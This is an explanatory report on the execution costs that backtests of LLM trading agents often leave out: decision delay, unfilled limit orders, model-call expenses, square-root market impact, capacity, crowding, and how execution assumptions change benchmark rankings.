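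Speeding up one component may not shorten the total delay much. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that searches its records of past trades by comparing numerical indicators instead of text. This cut each search from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006, which would save about 1% of a four-minute decision. The system also runs its analyst agents in parallel, so their delay depends on the slowest agent rather than their combined time. That could save more in a system with many agents.

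An agent's schedule often adds more delay than the model's response time. An agent that checks the news every 15 minutes sees a story 7.5 minutes late on average. The agents in rta-bench-1 decide after every fifth close, so the average delay between a headline and the next decision is about two and a half trading days.

Some systems also miss signals while they are busy. Letteri's system checks prices once a minute and runs one decision at a time. In one logged case, an unusual price move started a run that lasted from 11:48:12 to 11:49:10. The system discarded a signal for another coin that came at 11:48:13. A backtest that processes every signal would include that trade.

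Xia and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the delay. A fast model can handle routine decisions and pass only the difficult ones to a slower model, or developers can train a small model to imitate a large one. Either may reduce accuracy, so it helps only if the time saved is worth more than the accuracy lost. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) builds this trade-off into its benchmarks, one of which simulates high-frequency trading. In that simulation, an action's reward depends on the state of the market when the action arrives, not when the model started its calculation.

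### How fast an edge disappears

A simple model of the trade-off assumes that the edge halves over each fixed interval, its half-life:

edge left = edge at publication × 2^(−delay ÷ half-life)

Suppose a story gives a trader an edge of 20 bp at publication, with a half-life of five minutes. An agent that trades five minutes later has 10 bp left before costs. The table subtracts 7 bp for the costs of the short sale above, excluding the 3 bp for delay because the decay already accounts for it.

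| Delay | Edge left (bp) | After 7 bp of costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 minute | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 minutes | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 minutes | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 minutes | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.3 | −6.7 |

The trade stops being profitable after a delay of about 7.6 minutes. An agent that checks the news every 15 minutes and then takes four minutes to decide would earn an average of 4.8 bp before costs and lose money after them, even though its forecasts are good.

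The half-life in this example is an assumption. To estimate a real one, an evaluator can recalculate the average profit as if every order had arrived 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes late. These measurements are safer than the formula, because prices often jump at the first trade after a story instead of drifting smoothly. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran a version of this test with delays of several days and found that longer delays hurt LLM agents' results more. This suggests that some edges last for days and would lose little from a delay of a few minutes.

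### Who wins the races

Some trading opportunities have a half-life much shorter than a single model call. When public news changes a stock's value, traders rush to trade against every order still waiting at the old price, while the owners of those orders rush to cancel them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm has to pay for speed to avoid being the slow one.

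Ordinary market data do not show these races because the data omit orders that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest stocks over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading volume.

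An LLM agent that takes four minutes to decide cannot compete in speed races, because its decision takes more than 20 million times as long as the typical winning margin. Its costs from these races depend on whether it uses market or limit orders. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races account for about 17% of the cost of trading against waiting orders, or roughly half a basis point per trade, which is minor for an agent that sends a few market orders a day. An agent that leaves limit orders in the book during four minutes of model calls is exposed to the same losses as firms outside the top six, which supplied 58% of the waiting orders that traders hit in races.

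Prediction markets are slower, but fast programs appear to take much of the easy profit there too. On Polymarket, a YES and a NO contract on the same question together pay exactly $1. If YES costs $0.55 and NO costs $0.42, a trader who buys both for $0.97 is sure to make $0.03. The same applies to a set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as the candidates in an election. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million from such mispricings between April 2024 and April 2025. The most profitable account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts took about a fifth of the total. Judging by how often they traded, the largest accounts were probably automated.

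Those figures probably overstate the risk-free profit. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules to the same twelve months and found only $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues group an account's trades over about an hour, so their total may include trades where someone bought one contract, waited through a price change and then bought the other. Gebele and colleagues require the trader to assemble the full set within ten minutes, or to buy contracts and convert them through Polymarket's software within about ten seconds. They also exclude YES and NO pairs on a single question, because Polymarket keeps one order book for both. In a week of recorded data, the two sides mirrored each other exactly except for 20 brief feed errors. The strict count may miss some real arbitrage, but it is closer to what a trader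 could have locked in.

The profits have also become smaller and harder to catch. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in early 2024 to $0.08 by early 2026. Among mispricings with a known duration, the median lasted about 16 seconds on one side of the market and 8 on the other, though the second figure comes from only five cases. More than half of all mispricings lasted at least 50 minutes, long enough for a slow agent to trade on. But nearly all mispricings paid out only when the event was settled, so traders had to lock up money until then.

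Cheng and colleagues looked for similar mispricings in 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found seven within single markets, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds, and 290 between related markets, with a median of 16 seconds. These durations are rough because they could check prices only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds. In about three quarters of the 290 cases, the quantity on offer averaged only 14.8 shares. At the median return of about 1%, a trade of that size would earn about 15 cents.

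### Orders that do not fill

Many simulations assume that a limit order fills as soon as the market price reaches the limit. In a real order book, the order joins the back of a queue and may fill only partly or not at all.

Filled limit orders are not a random sample of those placed. A waiting buy order always fills when the price falls through it, but often does not when the price rises. *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* (2024) builds its model on this asymmetry. Traders call the general problem adverse selection, meaning that the trades you get tend to be the ones others are glad to make.

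Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with real orders in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*. Over one week they posted 232,897 orders of the smallest allowed size in bitcoin perpetual futures on Binance, a crypto exchange. They cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. The more likely an order was to fill, the worse the price moved afterwards. When equal quantities were waiting on both sides of the book, about half the orders filled, which is roughly the rate expected if orders fill almost only when the next price move goes against them.

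The value of a waiting order is therefore

value = probability of a fill × average edge when the order fills

Suppose an agent correctly forecasts that the price has a 60% chance of rising by 10 bp and a 40% chance of falling by 10 bp. The half-spread is 1 bp, so a purchase at the bid gains 11 bp if the price rises and loses 9 bp if it falls. A buy order at the bid always fills before a fall but only a quarter of the time before a rise, so its fill rate is 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%.

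| Assumption | Calculation | Average result per order (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| Every limit order fills | 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 | 3.0 |
| A random 55% of limit orders fill | 0.55 × 3.0 | 1.65 |
| Fills depend on the price move | 0.6 × 0.25 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 | −1.95 |
| Market order at the ask | 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 | 1.0 |

A simulator with the correct fill rate still shows a profit if it picks the fills at random, although the real average edge on filled orders is −3.5 bp. *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) recommends filling every order that the price moves through and applying a fill probability only to the others, as in the third row.

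The market order does better here because it captures all the rises, but any fee above 1 bp would wipe out its profit. Albers and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where a larger quantity waiting to buy than to sell predicts a price rise, but the taker fee exceeds the short-term profit.

Fill rates from historical data can also mislead. Albers and colleagues cite a study that found a fill rate below 2% in the same market conditions where their own orders filled about half the time. The study counted other traders' orders, which are often cancelled. A simulation without queue data can use a cautious rule that counts a buy order as filled only when a later trade takes place below its limit. This rule misses some good fills, so the result is more likely to be too low than too high.

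When a buy order fills only partly, the unfilled part is usually the part that would have made money, because the price rose before a seller arrived. An agent that needs the full quantity then has to buy the rest at a higher price. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) simulates a trading program that posts limit orders first and switches to market orders if less than 90% of the planned quantity has filled after three quarters of the allotted time. A backtest of such a program should use the ask price at the moment of the switch, not the price at the start.

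Strategies that need two trades at once also risk the second price moving after the first trade is made. In the Polymarket example, a trader might buy YES at 0.55 and then find that NO has risen from 0.42 to 0.47. The pair now costs 1.02, so the trader must either accept a loss of 2 cents or hold an ordinary bet on the outcome.

### The price of model calls

Model calls are also a trading expense, but their cost does not depend on the size of the trade. If an agent makes a decision every 15 minutes during a 6.5-hour trading day, and each decision costs $0.50 in model calls, it makes 26 decisions and spends $13 a day, or $3,276 over 252 trading days.

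| Capital | Model calls as a share of capital, per year |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 33% |
| $100,000 | 3.3% |
| $1 million | 0.33% |
| $10 million | 0.03% |

An account needs about $328,000 to keep the model bill below 1% of its value a year. Every decision adds to the bill, even if it leads to no trade. With one decision a day, the bill falls to $126 a year, or 1.3% of a $10,000 account, but the agent then takes much longer to respond to news. Because the schedule sets both the bill and the delay, a backtest should use the same schedule to calculate both.

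Letteri's system limits model costs by calling its models only after an unusual price move, so it ran 157 times in five days. At 50 cents a run, the models would still cost about 27 bp of the average $188 position, more than the highest trading cost Letteri considered. The actual cost was probably lower because the system used a small open-weight model.

Charging for model calls can make a strategy look worse than it is when the account is small. An evaluator can rescale that charge for a larger account, but must then also rescale the cost of moving the price, which grows with order size.

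## Estimating how much the agent's own orders move the price

Market impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) defines it as the actual return minus the return that would have occurred if the trader had stayed out of the market. Evaluators can observe only one of these returns, either the one without the agent in a replay of past data or the one with the agent in live trading, so they have to estimate impact from studies of many other orders.

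Replaying a recorded order book helps only with small orders. The simulator can charge for the waiting shares that one order uses up, as in the earlier 10,000-share example. But *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the shares on display at any moment usually amount to only about 1% of a stock's daily volume. Traders therefore split large orders into pieces and send them over minutes or hours. In a replay, each piece trades against a book that has refilled as if the earlier pieces had never been sent, whereas real sellers would have raised their offers.

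Some simulators generate a market that reacts to the agent's orders. In the one that Jafree and colleagues used, each trade makes further orders more likely. Slippage on the same purchase was about 2.6 times as high when the purchase was nearly twice the volume of everyone else's trading as when it was about 5% of that volume. For a sale, slippage was only 1.3 times as high. These figures depend on how well the artificial traders imitate real ones, so most evaluators use a formula fitted to real orders instead.

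### The square-root law

The standard formula is

impact = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the stock's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) and Y is a constant of roughly one. If a stock moves 2% on a typical day and the agent buys 1% of the daily volume, the estimated impact is 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 bp. An order four times as large has twice the impact.

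The price follows the same curve while the order fills. After a quarter of the order, it has moved half of the final distance. On average across the order, the agent pays two thirds of the final impact, or about 13 bp in this example.

One explanation assumes that, among traders who are willing to sell but have not yet posted an order, few would sell near the current price, and their number at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current one. The quantity available within a distance x then grows with x², so how far a buyer pushes the price grows with the square root of the quantity bought. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) point out that this model produces the law only for orders that make up a large share of trading, whereas real data show it for much smaller orders. The cause is still disputed, but the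 formula is based on measurements rather than on any one explanation.

### The evidence for it

The most complete test of the square-root law is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which uses records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Sato and Kanazawa treated a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction on the same day as parts of one large order. They then estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size, which is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line, in 2,299 stock samples.

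The average exponent was 0.489. The same procedure also gave 0.489 on simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the small shortfall from 0.5 comes from the method. The estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493. The study covers only one exchange and leaves out the parts of orders that traders filled with limit orders.

Older studies used the records of single firms. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) analysed 29,509 orders in S&P 500 stocks that Citigroup executed between 2001 and 2003. They separated a permanent part of the impact, still present half an hour after the order ended, from a temporary part that depends on the speed of trading. The permanent part was roughly proportional to order size. The temporary part grew with the trading rate to the power 0.6, and they rejected an exponent of 0.5. The difference is modest,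 since a hundredfold increase in the trading rate multiplies the temporary impact by about 16 with an exponent of 0.6 and by 10 with 0.5. Sato and Kanazawa list 14 earlier results for stocks, futures, options and bitcoin, with exponents between 0.4 and 0.7.

Y is less certain than the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84, while Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues found about 0.4 in US stocks. Both studies measured volatility by the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, which for a random walk averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation instead would make their values roughly 1.3 and 0.6.

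Two studies that reconstructed large orders from anonymous trade data found lower values of Y. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports values typically close to 0.5. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after a bias correction. Y = 1 is a reasonable starting value, and the calculation is worth repeating with 0.5 and 1.5.

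### Where the law holds, and linear models

Older economic theory assumes that impact is proportional to order size, with a slope called Kyle's lambda. The table compares the two rules for a stock with 2% daily volatility, using Y = 1 and a linear slope chosen so that both rules give the same impact for an order of 1% of daily volume.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Square-root rule (bp) | Linear rule (bp) |
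|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 63 | 200 |

A flat charge can be right for only one order size.

Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues studied about 8 million orders by US institutions and found that impact follows the square root of order size between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below 0.1%, impact was closer to linear. An evaluator who measures impact on small orders and scales it up with the square root could therefore underestimate the impact of larger ones. Suppose an order of 1% of daily volume has an impact of 20 bp and the linear range ends at 0.1%. An order of 0.01% then has an impact of about 0.6 bp, rather than the 2 bp the square root would give. Scaling up from 0.6 bp with the square root predicts only 6 bp for the 1% order.

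Researchers disagree about the edges of this range. *Beyond the square root* (2014), which also covers several million US orders, argues for a logarithm. That curve is nearly straight for small orders and flatter than a square root for very large ones. The Apple study favoured the square root over the logarithm and a straight line. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found a square root even for the individual pieces of orders in Tokyo, provided the market has enough time to absorb them.

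Bonart argues that impact is closer to linear for traders with strong short-term information. Their impact is also harder to measure, because part of the price rise after a well-informed purchase would have happened anyway.

### Trading quickly or slowly

An agent with a large order has to choose how long to take over it. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, treated this as a trade-off between cost and risk. In the simplest version of their linear model, a trader buys X shares at a constant rate over a time T:

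expected cost = ½γX² + ηX² ÷ T

variance of cost = σ²X²T ÷ 3

Here γ is the permanent impact per share, η is the temporary impact per unit of trading speed, and σ is the price volatility in dollars. Slower trading reduces the temporary cost but leaves more time for the price to move. A trader who minimises expected cost plus λ times the variance, where λ measures risk aversion, should take T = √(3η ÷ (λσ²)). This time does not depend on order size because the model assumes linear costs.

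Almgren, Thum and colleagues estimated the cost of buying 10% of a day's volume in IBM shares, which had a daily volatility of 1.57%. The risk column below adds the standard deviation of the average purchase price, assuming the shares are bought at a constant rate and the price follows a random walk.

| Time taken (trading days) | Expected cost (bp) | Risk (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 41 |
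| 0.5 | 18 | 64 |

The square-root law does not include trading time, T, so under that law trading more slowly adds risk without reducing impact. Bouchaud and colleagues criticise a model that predicts 3.2 times as much impact when an order of the same size is traded ten times as fast. They argue that a difference this large would be impossible to miss and does not exist. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues also found that impact in the square-root range depends mainly on order size. Their sample is more than 200 times as large as Citigroup's, so a simulation should not assume that slow trading reduces impact unless the agent's own records show it. A news-reading agent also loses its edge as it waits.

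Despite this disagreement, the two approaches give similar totals. For the IBM order, the square-root law with Y between 0.5 and 1 gives an average cost of 17 to 33 bp, about the same range as in the table.

### Capacity

Because impact grows with order size, each strategy has a size beyond which more money earns less profit. Let a be the edge per trade after spread, fees and delay but before impact. Then

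profit = Q × (a − Yσ√(Q ÷ V))

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives a = (3/2)Yσ√(Q ÷ V), so the best size is

Q ÷ V = (2a ÷ 3Yσ)²

At the most profitable order size, price impact equals two thirds of the edge. Profit falls to zero at Q ÷ V = (a ÷ Yσ)², which is 2.25 times that size.

The table applies this to a stock with 2% daily volatility and $100 million of daily volume, assuming Y = 1 and an agent with an edge of 30 bp.

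| Order | Share of daily volume | Impact (bp) | Edge left (bp) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 28 | $28 |
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 10 | 20 | $500 |
| $1 million | 1% | 20 | 10 | $1,000 |
| $2.25 million | 2.25% | 30 | 0 | $0 |
| $4 million | 4% | 40 | −10 | −$4,000 |

The percentage return is highest for the smallest order, but the dollar profit is highest when the order is 1% of daily volume. *The market impact of large trading orders* gives this as the reason some hedge funds stop accepting new money once they reach a critical size.

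The maximum profit is 4a³V ÷ (27Y²σ²). Because the edge a is cubed, overestimating it by a factor of two overestimates the maximum profit by a factor of eight. Y is squared in the denominator, so using 0.5 instead of 1 makes the estimate four times as large.

A large edge in a small stock may therefore be worth very little. Suppose an agent has an edge of 60 bp in a stock with 5% daily volatility and $1 million of daily volume. Its most profitable order is $6,400, which earns about $13. With an edge of only 10 bp in a stock with 1.5% daily volatility and $5 billion of daily volume, the most profitable order is $9.9 million, which earns about $3,300. The drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found after news was strongest in small companies, where capacity is lowest.

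### What happens to the price afterwards

The profit formula subtracts the full final impact once per position. This is a compromise, because the true cost depends on how the agent exits and how much of the impact has faded by then. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, impact peaks near the end of an order and then decays, falling close to zero if the trader had no special information. If the impact has decayed this far before the agent sells the same quantity, the agent pays about two thirds of the peak on each trade. If some impact remains, the agent sells at a slightly higher price, so the two trades cost less in total. The table shows how the 30 bp example changes.

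| How the position ends | Impact cost | Best size | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held until it pays out, with no sale | 2/3 of peak | 2.25% | 5.06% |
| Charge used in the formula | Full peak | 1.00% | 2.25% |
| Sold after the impact has faded | 4/3 of peak | 0.56% | 1.27% |

The decay also affects how to value open positions, because an agent that has just finished buying has its shares valued at a price its own purchase raised. With a peak impact of 20 bp and an average cost of 13 bp, the account shows a gain of about 7 bp that may vanish as the price settles. A live record that ends soon after large purchases can include such gains.

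The price impact of repeated orders in the same direction accumulates. Bonart estimates that a trader who keeps buying 1% to 2% of daily volume could push the price up by about a quarter of a day's volatility in a week and a full day's volatility in three months. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, that is about 50 bp after a week and 200 bp after three months. A simulation that treats each day's order as independent of earlier ones would miss this accumulation.

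### Many copies of the same agent

If many accounts run the same model on the same news, they may place similar orders at the same time. In *Co-impact* (2018), Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues studied how the price impacts of simultaneous orders combine, using about 7.7 million orders from the same US database as the crossover study. They compared adding up the impact of each order with adding up the orders first and taking the square root of the total. The data favoured the second method, with purchases and sales cancelling out, so the market reacts to the net quantity regardless of who is trading.

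Suppose 100 copies of an agent each buy 0.01% of the daily volume of a stock with 2% volatility. One copy trading alone would move the price 2 bp. Together they buy 1% of daily volume and move the price 20 bp, so each copy faces ten times the impact it would have alone. If 70 copies buy and 30 sell, the net purchase is 0.4% of daily volume and the impact is about 13 bp.

Copies of an agent can also use up its edge. In the capacity example, one agent does best by buying 1% of daily volume. If two copies each do this, the impact is 28 bp and each keeps less than 2 bp of its 30 bp edge. With three copies, the impact is 35 bp and all three lose money.

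Human institutions crowd much less than this. In the co-impact study, the correlation between the directions of different managers' orders was only about 0.025. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) attributes such agreement mainly to similar strategies, and copies of one model have much more in common than similar strategies. The section on live accounts covers how much real agents herd.

### Participation caps

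Many simulators limit each order to a fixed share of trading volume, called a participation cap, and leave the rest unfilled. The cap keeps simulated orders within the range where researchers have reliable data. Almgren, Thum and colleagues do not claim accuracy for orders above a few percent of daily volume. Bucci and colleagues found that impact seems to flatten or even fall above 10%, but they think this reflects how traders behave, for example by buying more when the price happens to drop. A simulator that copied the flattening would underestimate the cost of large orders.

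A simulator that caps order size should still charge for impact. An order capped at 10% of daily volume has an estimated impact of 63 bp in a stock with 2% daily volatility. The simulator should calculate the cap from past volume, such as the average of the previous ten days, because nobody knows the day's total while the market is open.

A cap on an order's share of daily volume can allow trades that are impossible at the assumed speed. The US trading day has 390 minutes, so an average minute has about 0.26% of the day's volume. An order for 1% of daily volume that fills in one minute is almost four times the average minute's volume. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the square-root law holds only for orders executed neither too quickly nor too slowly. A second cap, on the order's share of the volume traded while it executes, prevents this error.

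### From $10,000 to millions

To discount a small account's return, an evaluator can multiply each order in the trade log by the ratio of claimed capital to tested capital. The evaluator then applies the caps, calculates the impact from each stock's volatility and past volume, and adds up the profits again. Without the log, the evaluator can make a rougher estimate by assuming a typical order size and scaling the impact with the square root of capital.

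Suppose an agent earns 30 bp per round trip before impact and replaces its portfolio 100 times a year. It spreads its money equally over ten stocks, each with 2% volatility and $100 million of daily volume. The returns below are summed without compounding.

| Account | Order per stock | Impact (bp) | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 0.6 | 29% |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 6.3 | 24% |
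| $10 million | $1 million | 20 | 10% |
| $22.5 million | $2.25 million | 30 | 0% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 63 | −33% |

Increasing the money from $10,000 to $10 million multiplies it by 1,000 and the price impact by about 32. Spreading the money over more stocks raises capacity, but only if the agent has the same edge in each of them.

Real-money results from a small account need the same discount, because the impact of its orders is too small to measure. The 0.6 bp impact of a $1,000 order is tiny compared with price changes of about 200 bp a day. If each order took a full day, the agent would need about 400,000 orders to measure the impact with a t-statistic of 2. Even in the Citigroup data, which had much larger orders, the fitted model explained less than 1% of the variation in costs.

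Letteri's cost formula includes a square-root term with a coefficient of 0.8, but the cost scenarios described earlier leave it out, so they can't be used to judge a larger account. Prediction market order books are often so thin that the quantity on offer limits an agent well before this formula becomes useful.

The capital in the calculation should include every account that runs the agent. If a company sells the agent in the table to 500 customers with $20,000 each, and their orders coincide, the customers trade like one $10 million account. Each customer should then expect a return of about 10% a year, even though a test on a single $20,000 account would show about 29%.

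## Testing the result when the report leaves assumptions out

The checks so far need order sizes, trade times and turnover, which published reports often omit. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies for six threats to a trading claim. Trading costs were relevant in 14 of the studies, but none of the 14 gave an adequate account of them. Seven gave a partial account and seven gave no account.

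To meet the standard, a study only had to state a commission and at least one other cost, such as slippage, for all its trading tests. MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, got partial credit for a flat cost of 5 bp per trade. ATLAS, a multi-agent trading system, got partial credit for stating that it leaves out execution costs.

Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, audited 30 studies and found that 14 reported some information about costs or turnover, all of them incompletely according to the study-by-study codes. Timing was better documented, with seven studies specifying clearly when a decision becomes a trade and another 19 doing so in part.

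Both counts look worse than Xia and colleagues' finding of explicit costs in 47 of 80 studies, probably because the two audits required more detail. Neither audit used a random sample, and reviewers can read the same paper differently. For example, Xu and colleagues recorded a proportional fee for CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency agent, while Yao and Zheng recorded no cost treatment.

A profit reported without some costs may still be real, but the omission can hide a large loss. Xu and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues' reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after. The standard error over a single year is about 1, so neither figure is clearly above zero. Readers also cannot check the drop, because the published numbers are not enough to recalculate the ratio or account for every cost.

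### Filling in the missing numbers

When a report gives neither costs nor turnover, a reader can try several values of each. Suppose an agent beat its benchmark by 8 percentage points in a year before costs. The table shows how much of that lead remains after costs, without compounding.

| Round trips a year | 5 bp each | 10 bp each | 20 bp each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
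| 250 | −4.5 | −17.0 | −42.0 |

An agent that replaces its portfolio monthly keeps most of its lead at any of these costs, while one that replaces it daily loses its lead at all of them, so turnover is the first number to ask for.

Yao and Zheng ran a similar test on ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. Their "LLM" strategy is a fixed formula that combines price trends, recent price jumps and market volatility. It stands in for a language model and makes no model calls. Trading costs apply to each purchase and each sale.

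| Strategy | Return with no costs | 10 bp per trade | 25 bp per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 120% | 120% | 120% |
| Stand-in for an LLM agent | 147% | 131% | 108% |
| The same without price jumps | 135% | 116% | 90% |
| Moving average | 124% | 110% | 90% |

With no costs, all three active strategies beat buying and holding. At 10 bp per trade, only the stand-in does, and at 25 bp, none does. The stand-in loses its lead at about 17 bp.

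The example may also make the closing-price mistake described earlier, because its formula sets the portfolio after a day's close but credits it with the return from that close to the next.

### Re-pricing the trades or re-running the agent

When a report leaves out an execution assumption, an evaluator can calculate the result under several execution settings and report the range. This can be done by re-pricing or re-running.

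Re-pricing keeps the list of trades and changes only the fill prices and costs. It needs no model calls, and any change in profit comes from execution alone. Xu and colleagues recommend doing this first, with the capital and the size of each trade held fixed. On a fixed list, higher costs always lower the final value, but the Sharpe ratio can rise if the costs fall on the most profitable days, because that makes the returns less variable.

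Re-pricing misses how execution changes later decisions. If an agent orders 1,000 shares and only 400 fill, it has a smaller position and more cash than it planned for at its next decision. It might then buy the rest, choose another stock or do nothing, and the original trade list contains none of these choices.

Re-running the agent captures this feedback but adds the model's randomness. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, changing only the random seed moved a model's final return by an average of 5.2 percentage points. A single re-run that finishes 3 points lower is therefore weak evidence about execution. If the results are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. An evaluator would then need more than 40 runs under each setting to detect a 2-point effect with a t-statistic of 2.

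Re-pricing the recorded trades is enough to test the effect of fees, spread and short delays. Missed fills, cash limits and long delays require re-running the agent, because they change what it holds when it makes its next decision.

### How far one agent's return can move

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, built TradeArena, a simulator that can run the same agent under different execution rules. The comparison below uses a rule-based agent that follows price momentum and simulated news. It traded three invented assets over 120 periods, and the figures are averages over three sets of random prices.

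| Execution | Return | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 48.6% | 96.5% |
| Default, with costs, delay and partial fills | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Longer delay | 33.0% | 72.2% |

In separate stress tests, high latency reduced the default return more than high costs did, to 27.6% compared with 38.3%.

Xue repeated the main comparison on 30 sets of prices. The agent beat buy-and-hold by 19.0 percentage points with ideal execution, 13.7 with the default settings and 2.6 with high latency (95% interval 0.1 to 5.2). Buy-and-hold traded under the default settings in all three comparisons. A fairer test would give it the same execution as the agent.

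The gap was much larger on real prices. Xue ran the same agent with weekly decisions on the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. It gained 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with the default settings, while buy-and-hold gained 14.3%. The simulator rejected 62 of the agent's orders under the default settings and none under ideal execution. The difference in returns comes to about 11% a year, which is a lot for weekly trading in such liquid markets, so the default settings may be too harsh. But a reader who saw only the ideal result could not tell where between 13.6% and 96.5% a real account would have finished.

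Worse execution can even improve the result of a short test. Over 40 hourly decisions in 51 US stocks, adding delay turned the agent's 1.4% loss into a 2.0% gain, because the delay happened to leave it with different holdings that did better that week.

### When the ranking changes too

Many benchmarks rank agents. If execution lowered every agent's return equally, even an unrealistic simulator would produce the same ranking. In October 2026, *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, also by Xue, used TradeArena to test whether rankings change with execution assumptions.

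The experiment compared twelve trading policies. Seven were simple rules, such as buy-and-hold, momentum and random allocation. The other five used LLMs from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each LLM returned one number between −1 and 1 for each asset, and shared code turned these numbers into trades. Every policy started with $100,000 and made 12 decisions on two invented assets. Prices were calm, volatile or subject to sudden jumps, with ten random paths of each type.

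Each policy traded each path under six execution settings, a total of 2,160 runs. Another 302 runs repeated some of the LLM runs to measure the models' randomness, bringing the total to 2,462.

| Setting | Delay (bars) | Largest share of a bar's volume | Spread (bp) | Impact coefficient κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.15 |
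| Long delay | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Low volume limit | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 20 | 0.30 |

The simulator calculates each fill from the closing price of the bar in which the order arrives:

fill price = close × (1 ± [spread ÷ 2 + 2 bp + κ × shares filled ÷ volume + 0.1 × (high − low) ÷ close])

The sign is plus for purchases and minus for sales. The last term makes trading more expensive when prices swing widely within the bar, and the near-ideal setting omits it. There is also a 1 bp commission. For example, buying 350 shares under the wide-spread setting, in a bar with a volume of one million shares and a price range of 1%, costs 22.5 bp before commission: 10 bp for half the spread, 2 bp for basic slippage, 0.5 bp for impact and 10 bp for the price range.

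Xue measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of policy pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Twelve policies form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.82 means that about 6 pairs changed order, and 0.21 means that about 26 did.

The table compares the near-ideal ranking with the default one, with 95% intervals for two of the Sharpe ratio figures.

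| Market | Tau, ranked by Sharpe ratio | Tau, ranked by total return |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.82 (0.48 to 0.94) | 0.97 |
| Volatile | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.52) | 0.70 |
| Sudden jumps | 0.52 | 0.61 |

In the volatile market, simple rules took the top five places under near-ideal execution. Under default execution, every LLM policy moved up two to seven places, and LLM policies took four of the top five. The choice of fill rule could therefore have determined which group a benchmark reported as the winner. Neither ranking is evidence that one group trades better, because the intervals for the leading policies' Sharpe ratios overlapped widely.

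The intervals for tau are also wide and overlap slightly, so the experiment does not firmly establish that rankings are less stable in volatile markets. The Sharpe ratio adds more noise because each run provides only 12 returns for estimating the standard deviation. A one-bar delay can change one or two of those returns, which may change the Sharpe ratio a lot but the final balance very little.

### Why some policies moved more than others

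Turnover explains part of the reordering. Xue split the policies into three groups by turnover. In the volatile market, tau was 0.67 within each group and 0.21 for the full list, which means much of the reordering was between policies that trade at different rates. Each group had only four policies, so this is a rough guide.

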